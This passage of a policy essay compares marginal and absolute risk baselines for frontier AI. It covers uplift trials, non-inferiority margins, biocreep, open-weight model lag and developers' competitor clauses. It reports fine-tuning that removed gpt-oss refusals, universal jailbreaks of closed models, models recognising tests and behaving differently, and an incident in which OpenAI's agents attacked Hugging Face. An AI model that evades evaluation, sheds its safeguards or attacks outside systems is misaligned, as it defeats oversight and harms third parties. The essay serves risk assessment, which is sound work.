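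*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval, which helps with both problems. It also recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false positives, but in a safety test it also makes real uplift easier to miss.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) draws on a ten-person pilot to argue that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. It argues that this is enough because regulators don't currently need a single go or no-go answer from these studies. The conversations that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed show how useful such detail can be. But a developer that applies a marginal criterion needs a yes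 or no answer, which a description of ten people can't provide.

### Testing against a stated margin

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to check whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a stated margin. In an uplift trial, "worse" would mean that more people succeed at the harmful task. The developer would state the largest acceptable uplift in advance, and the model would pass only if the whole 95% interval for the measured uplift was below it. A small trial produces a wide interval, so a developer could no longer get a favourable result by testing too few people.

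In the laboratory trial, the difference on the core tasks was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7. The table shows which margins that result would satisfy. It also shows how large a new trial would have to be for a model with no uplift to have a 90% chance of passing, and for a model whose uplift equals the margin to have at most a 2.5% chance. The calculation assumes that 6.6% of controls succeed.

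| Largest acceptable uplift | Would the 2025 result pass? | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Yes | 130 |
| 5 points | No | 520 |
| 2 points | No | 3,200 |
| 0.5 points | No | 52,000 |

With the earlier limit of 0.05 additional expected attacks a year and ten attempts a year, the largest acceptable uplift is 0.5 percentage points. No laboratory could run a trial large enough to detect an uplift that small, so researchers can confirm only that a model stays within much looser limits.

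Drug regulators face a similar choice when they decide how much less effective a new drug may be than the standard one. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* describes two ways to set this margin. One typically preserves at least half of the standard drug's known effect, and the other uses the smallest loss that matters to patients. Researchers are supposed to use the narrower margin, but they may choose a wide one to avoid the cost of a huge trial. AI developers would have the same incentive to choose a wide margin.

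A badly designed trial can also make a model pass. *Through the looking glass*, a paper on non-inferiority trials, explains that a trial unable to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one will find them similar, which counts as a pass. If a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, a model will appear to add little, however capable it is. This is one reason to be cautious about the pass at 10 points in the table. The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible. An uplift trial could similarly include a group advised by a human expert. If that group did no better than the controls, the task would be unsuitable for measuring help.

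### Biocreep

Even well-run non-inferiority trials can let standards decline, a form of baseline drift. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

Suppose the original drug cures 80% of patients, a placebo cures 60%, and a new drug passes its trial if it is shown to be no more than 5 percentage points worse than the previous drug. If each new drug is 3 points worse than the last and the trials are large enough to confirm that the loss is within the margin, every drug passes. The first three new drugs cure 77%, 74% and 71% of patients, and the seventh cures 59%, which is worse than the placebo.

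In a simulation study, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) found that biocreep was rare unless a standard drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. This is somewhat reassuring for medicine, where new drugs can be better or worse than old ones. It is less reassuring for AI, because new models are usually more capable than their predecessors, so changes in uplift are more likely to go in one direction.

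Biocreep becomes more likely when patients don't keep to their assigned treatment. Switching to the other group's treatment makes the two groups more alike, which hides the difference between the drugs, and the weaker drug can then become the next standard. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The paper illustrates the effect with four successive drugs that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

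*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that biocreep can also occur with devices when researchers test new stents and valves only against the previous generation. A 2026 article on migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress*, recommends basing margins partly on the original trials against placebo. The equivalent for AI is a fixed baseline of people without AI. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* adds that researchers usually learn little from comparing two poorly studied therapies.

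### Does "internet only" still exclude AI?

Control participants who use AI cause the same problem as patients who switch treatments. If a share c of the controls get the full benefit of the model, then:

Measured uplift = (1 − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. If the whole control group uses it, the measured uplift is zero.

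Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 controls later reported occasionally using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Others may have hidden their use, but it would have to be widespread to conceal a large effect. Zhang and colleagues had their controls turn off AI summaries but could not rule out that they used AI elsewhere. The researchers thought cheating was unlikely on the written tasks because most of those participants were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good scores.

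These precautions create a control group that is increasingly unlike the public. Search engines now show AI answers by default, so an internet without AI approximates the tools of several years ago. The AI-free internet is a fixed baseline, while the ordinary internet is a rolling one. Suppose 10% of people succeed with an AI-free internet, 22% with ordinary search and 25% with a new model. The new model's uplift is then 15 percentage points over the fixed baseline and 3 over the rolling one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the comparison group has access to AI.

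Giving participants better non-AI sources can also reduce measured uplift. In one of Zhang and colleagues' eight problem sets, both groups received the key research paper. The controls scored 58% and the people with models scored 53%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers suspect that the paper gave the controls much of the information they would otherwise have had to find, although an error in the instructions and some refusals by models also affected the result.

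### What a trial leaves out

Real projects are longer and harder than the trials. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. The other two trials from 2026 involved no laboratory work, and Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours to write a plan.

A result for single tasks doesn't directly give the effect on a whole project. If three independent tasks were each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, all three together would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gave 1.32 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. An AI model might help more, or less, with the parts of a project that they left out.

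A trial limited to novices could also miss most of the risk a model adds. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more expertise because they may already be able to plan an attack without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. As an invented example, suppose a model raises the chance of success from 0.010% to 0.014% for each of 1,000 novices, and from 2% to 4% for each of 20 trained people. The model then adds 0.04 expected successful attacks by novices and 0.4 by trained people.

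A trial also cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, or how likely an attack is without the model. If an uplift ratio of 1.4 applied to the whole risk, it could raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.14%, or from 5% to 7%, depending on the risk without the model. The same trial result is compatible with both, so it cannot establish whether total risk is below an absolute limit.

Historical records provide some of the missing information. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 23 of them, but no attack caused 100 or more casualties, the minimum in the trial's biological scenario. The researchers therefore had to base their threshold for such an attack on the four cases with at least ten casualties.

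## Comparisons with models already released

A laboratory trial takes months, and newer models are usually available by the time its results appear. Developers therefore often compare a new model's test scores with those of models that people can already use. This baseline can change within weeks because it consists of other AI models.

### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to judge how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapted its six steps from threat modelling in computer security:

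1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the baseline. They matter because a study might show, for example, that a model writes convincing phishing emails, but not that these emails get past the spam filters that already stop human-written ones.

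Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse. Six of the studies were incomplete, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk. One of the four found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but people could also find such information on the internet. A study with such a gap does not, on its own, show that open models have increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gap doesn't make the study wrong.

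They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk to be low for tools that find security flaws in software automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop.

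The first result depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions look weaker in 2026. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists an October test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

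### Who has to provide the evidence

Under the framework, people who warn about a model must describe the existing risk and defences and then show that the model increases the risk. If they can't, readers may conclude that the model is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects to this kind of inference. It argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. It would allow open release only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed, which moves the burden of proof to the developer.

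This objection applies more to how people use the framework than to the framework itself. Kapoor and colleagues call for more research on marginal risk and say that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has foreseen. But somebody has to decide what happens while the evidence is missing, and wrongly holding back a safe model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing a dangerous one, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing it.

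The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, faced the same lack of evidence in 2024. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concludes that marginal risk would be extremely difficult to quantify even if analysts could perfectly predict the performance of future models. It recommends that the government monitor open models using "leading indicators", or early warning signs. One indicator is the capabilities of the best closed models, because open models are likely to match them within months or years.

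NTIA's approach uses current closed models to predict the future baseline. It avoids restricting models on weak evidence, but it works only if the government can respond before open models catch up. Most organisations that commented to NTIA estimated that open models were six to 18 months behind closed ones, while Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

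In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about the larger model. The first was whether attackers could adapt it to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. This is close to an absolute criterion, though it limits the abilities of one model and not the total risk from all models. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, which is a marginal criterion with a rolling baseline.

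In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

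The biology version was trained to use a web browser and was also trained on expert material, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. The hacking version was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

The absolute check compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the adapted gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below High too. The marginal check compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2.

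| Test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Adapted gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in experts' unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better |
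| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit (average) | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

The hacking version improved slightly on the professional challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. In harder tests on simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. These zero scores can't show which model adds more risk, as a marginal check requires, but they are useful for an absolute check because they suggest that none of the models could yet carry out such an attack alone.

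Wallace and colleagues did not adapt the rival models as they did gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This made the marginal check harder for gpt-oss to pass, since they were comparing its worst case with its rivals' ordinary performance. The absolute check, however, may have been too easy to pass, because a determined attacker might have better training data or software than the researchers used and could then get more out of gpt-oss.

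Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that even the adapted versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

### Which check decided the release

The absolute check seems to have mattered more than the comparison with open models. OpenAI first asked whether gpt-oss could reach High, and said it chose to make the comparison even though the model had not reached that level. But Wallace and colleagues say they emphasized the comparison with existing technology more than for earlier OpenAI releases, because the company can do so little once the weights are public. They cite both results as reasons to think the release added little risk. Since gpt-oss passed both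 checks, we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if the model had passed only one.

The baseline for the marginal check changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. Qwen 3 Thinking was released eleven days before gpt-oss, according to dates collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI says these two newer models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly raise the level of biological ability among open models. A month earlier, gpt-oss might have seemed to add more risk. The comparison with o3 did not depend on competitors' releases.

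Wallace and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open models to High capability without any single large step. They add that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The speed of the rolling baseline depends largely on how long open models take to match closed ones. Researchers have measured this lag in different ways.

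| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to NTIA, 2024 | General ability | About 6 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks, with GLM-5.2 as the best open model | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

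The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and matched one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched older closed systems in these tests too.

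The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is near the upper end of AISI's range. The two organisations used different tests and models, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the gap is growing again. The lag also grows between open-model releases. If an open model matches a four-month-old closed model at release, and the next open model appears three months later, the lag will have reached seven months by then.

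The estimates are also uncertain. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 158 three days after Kimi K2.6. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so it might have been level with GPT-5.5 or much further behind.

An open-weight model can also be much less capable than the best closed models even when it lags by only a few months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight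 model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

### When a safeguard stops counting

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January with safeguards that block dangerous requests. If open models lag closed ones by four months, an open model of similar ability appears around 1 May; if they lag by seven months, it appears around 1 August. From then on, a rolling baseline includes this open model, which has no working safeguards, so the company can argue that its own safeguards make almost no difference. Against a fixed baseline of 2023 tools, the safeguards would still count in full.

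On these figures, a safeguard that looks essential at release can come to make little difference to marginal risk well within a year. A company that estimates risk over the twelve months after release would therefore have to predict when open models will catch up. Otherwise, its estimate will assume a baseline that holds for only part of that period.

The safeguard still has some value. If it prevents six successful attacks a year while attackers have no substitute, it prevents two if a substitute appears after four months, or 3.5 if one appears after seven. It may also prevent some afterwards, since not every attacker can switch easily. If the company releases a more capable model every few months, its safeguards delay attackers' access to each new set of abilities.

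The delay also gives defenders time. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in each of 1,000 computer systems, and defenders with early access repair 100 systems a month. The table shows how many systems would still be vulnerable when attackers got a similar model, and how long the systems would stay exposed in total, measured in system-months (one system vulnerable for one month).

| Defenders' head start | Systems still vulnerable | Total exposure (system-months) |
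|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 months | 600 | 1,800 |
| 7 months | 300 | 450 |

A four-month delay reduces total exposure by 64%, and a seven-month delay reduces it by 91%. A marginal comparison made after the open model appears would not count this benefit, because the baseline would already include the repairs.

The benefit of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. If they repaired only ten systems a month, a four-month delay would reduce the exposure by about 8%. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI similarly says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Some defences against biological attacks, such as new vaccines or rules for companies that sell DNA, could take much longer than a few months.

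The Firefox test shows another limit of giving defenders a head start. A published patch can reveal a flaw to attackers before users have installed it, and someone who already has a capable open model can exploit each flaw as its patch appears. The head start doesn't help with flaws that defenders discover later, so they also have to deliver patches faster.

Open-weight developers can create a delay too. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, describe how the company released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its potential for misuse. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then offered broader access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders some time with the model before everyone can download it.

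### The safeguards of open models in 2026

How much risk an open model adds depends on both its ability and its willingness to comply with an attacker's requests. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and biology tasks that could serve harmful purposes, and The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would therefore not have needed the kind of training that Wallace and colleagues used to stop gpt-oss from refusing.

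Closed models have weak safeguards too. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can correct such weaknesses because the models run on their own servers, but Z.ai can't correct them in copies that people run themselves.

Better refusal training would help only against people who don't modify the model. Tse and colleagues think it is more promising to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. They cite studies in which models trained this way resisted later attempts to teach them harmful abilities. But such a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool.

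The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered its training data for hazardous biological knowledge and used only about half the usual amount of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless found that the model performed about as well on biology as they would expect from its general ability, and similarly to o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the reduction in biology data. The filtering may have been too light to make a difference, so the result doesn't rule out stricter methods.

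A developer that compares its model with an open rival needs to test both models as released and after an expert has modified them. If the rival refuses many requests and few people can remove its protections, a new model of similar ability could still make an attack easier for everyone else. This is less likely if the rival is GLM-5.2, which refused nothing in SaferAI's test.

### What benchmark scores miss

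Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only measure of how much a model adds to risk. Two models with the same score may differ in how much they cost to run, how easily people can adapt them and how often they produce false information. That last difference could determine whether a model helps a novice who can't recognize a false answer.

Most of their tests were also harmless substitutes for single steps in an attack. A model can answer questions about laboratory procedures well without enabling a beginner to carry them out, as the laboratory trial of novices suggested. Tests can also understate the risk, since some models can recognize when someone is testing them and may behave differently in ordinary use.

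Like uplift trials, benchmark scores don't show how many people attempt an attack. The Firefox test shows that an open model can produce working attacks cheaply, but not how many criminals have used one this way. Since open-weight developers can't monitor downloaded copies, Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs of misuse, such as abuse of similar models on companies' own servers and publicly shared modified versions. Someone who modifies a model privately and runs it on their own computer would leave neither of these signs.

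## What developers' policies and AI laws require

Williams and colleagues found that, of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk from competitors' models. The wording of these policies varies widely. Some treat a competitor's weak safeguards as grounds for an exception, while others include the comparison in the threshold itself. The policies are voluntary, but the EU and California now require large developers to manage or report severe risks, and their rules also contain baselines.

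### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. A competitor's weaker safeguards alone would not have qualified. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

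In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

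This clause was an exception to an absolute rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The rule covered the risk from Anthropic's own models, not the total from all developers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped both the absolute rule and the exception. Citing the collective action problem, Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promises to promote the industry list but does not commit to following it alone.

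Anthropic's own plans are close to the industry list for some dangers. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to maintain its existing protections and expects these to meet the industry standard. The gap is much larger for AI that could automate AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test its models systematically, but it does not guarantee that these measures will achieve a particular level of safety.

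Even the industry list is partly marginal. Its test for misuse is whether people become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, which depends on uplift. Its test for loss of control is closer to an absolute criterion, because the developer has to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

### Rules for relying on a marginal argument

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, it assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and it explains whether the benefits justify the risks. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' systems.

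More duties apply if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. It must then explain:

- how its present and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models or developing more capable ones
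- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, both the Board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

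Suppose Anthropic estimated a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe from all advanced AI systems, and thought that withdrawing its own systems would reduce this only to 2.9%. It could continue, but it would have to disclose that the risk was high, publish the analysis and obtain both approvals. Under an absolute limit of 1% on the total risk, it would have to stop.

Anthropic itself decides whether these rules apply, and it does not define "high" industry-wide risk or a "major role". If it underestimated the industry-wide risk, it would also not have to explain its marginal argument.

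### The baselines in Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. The February 2026 version stated no baseline and covered models that could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the May revision, a model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

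Because of that date, an Anthropic model that could replace such a specialist would meet the threshold even if a competitor had already released one that could. The revision also extended the threshold to weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, but a model must now be able to substitute for scarce experts, which is more demanding than giving significant help.

The threshold for automated AI research compares the pace of progress with what it would be without AI's help. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if AI capabilities are improving, or will improve, at twice the baseline rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if researchers' effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year,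 it would have to grow about 81-fold.

In July, Anthropic clarified how the threshold combines two baselines, the fastest sustained rate of progress without much help from AI and the rate expected now without AI. Suppose the first is 10 units a year and the second is 4. If AI keeps the pace at 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI. The threshold is still not met, because the pace must also be double the fastest historical rate, which would be 20. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is not good evidence of that.

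### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Its policy contains commitments for three situations, of which the first two concern such models:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
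- **All relevant competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that they can all make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The commitment to match careful competitors sets a rolling baseline that can become stricter, as under GAMAB, the French railway rule. But the commitment does not apply while even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic also has no clear lead, nothing on the list requires it to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. Developers are also most likely to use a marginal argument in this situation.

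The first commitment became more than hypothetical in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain.

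METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The November finding would oblige Anthropic to delay only if there were also clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic nevertheless postponed the first stage of training its next model from November by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever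 it thought this appropriate, so the delay is consistent with the policy but is not evidence that the policy would force one.

### OpenAI's conditions for weaker safeguards

OpenAI's original framework of 2023 did not mention competitors' models as a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, added a section on marginal risk. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, and does so without comparable protections. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it:

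- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's answer was in the clause's conditions, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists. They are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which would have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards before a competitor actually passed a threshold and did not require it to stay above the competitor's level.

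If all developers started with equal safeguards and followed OpenAI's rule, that last requirement would prevent any of them from making the first reduction, because none could point to a weaker competitor. The decline would have to start with a developer that had made no such promise. Once that developer lowered its safeguards, the others could lower theirs to just above its level, unless doing so would cause a "meaningful" increase in overall risk. OpenAI does not define "meaningful."

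In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's statement of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons for urgency: the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Both reasons concern OpenAI's own systems, not a competitor's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed Astra's Critical status on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 framework.

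### Four other developers

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the view that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It may also lower the security it recommends for a model if the model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

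Meta's February 2025 framework has the most demanding test for calling a model dangerous. A model reaches its "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Like the but-for test in law, this test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If either of two models would be enough for an attack, neither reaches the threshold, because the attack could occur without it.

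Read literally, the test could also exclude the only dangerous model in existence. If that model raised the chance of an attack from 20% to 60%, the attack might still have occurred without it. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition, so Meta may be more cautious in practice. They also point out that Meta weighs benefits when it decides how to release models below the critical threshold. If those benefits lead Meta to release a model with weaker safeguards, other developers could cite that model when they weaken their own.

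Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, includes a model's uplift over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, as one part of a wider assessment. This is a rolling baseline. Under Amazon's framework of the same month, the test is whether a model gives "material" uplift beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search. Amazon's baseline moves with every release if existing tools include chatbots; otherwise it is close to a baseline without AI.

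| Policy | Baseline | Trigger | Conditions or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | None stated | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | A developer at or near a capability threshold | That developer lacks equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge overall risk and press the US government to act |
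| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose | Industry-wide risk is high and a marginal argument supports going ahead | Publish further analysis; obtain two approvals if the argument plays a major role |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor's High or Critical model | The competitor lacks comparable safeguards | Confirm, announce, avoid a meaningful increase in risk and stay more protective |
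| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | The new model's abilities are not meaningfully different | May adjust its security level |
| Meta, 2025 | The world without this particular model | The catastrophic scenario would not otherwise occur | The model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Any assessment of a tracked capability | Uplift is one factor among several |
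| Amazon, 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Material uplift beyond them | The model meets the threshold |

Outsiders can see more when a policy uses the comparison with competitors to adjust safeguards than when it builds the comparison into a risk threshold. OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction in its safeguards that it makes because of a competitor. Meta's critical threshold covers only models that uniquely enable an attack. If a competitor's release means that Meta's next model no longer uniquely enables one, the model doesn't reach the threshold, and Meta has no reduction in safeguards to announce.

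### The EU Code of Practice

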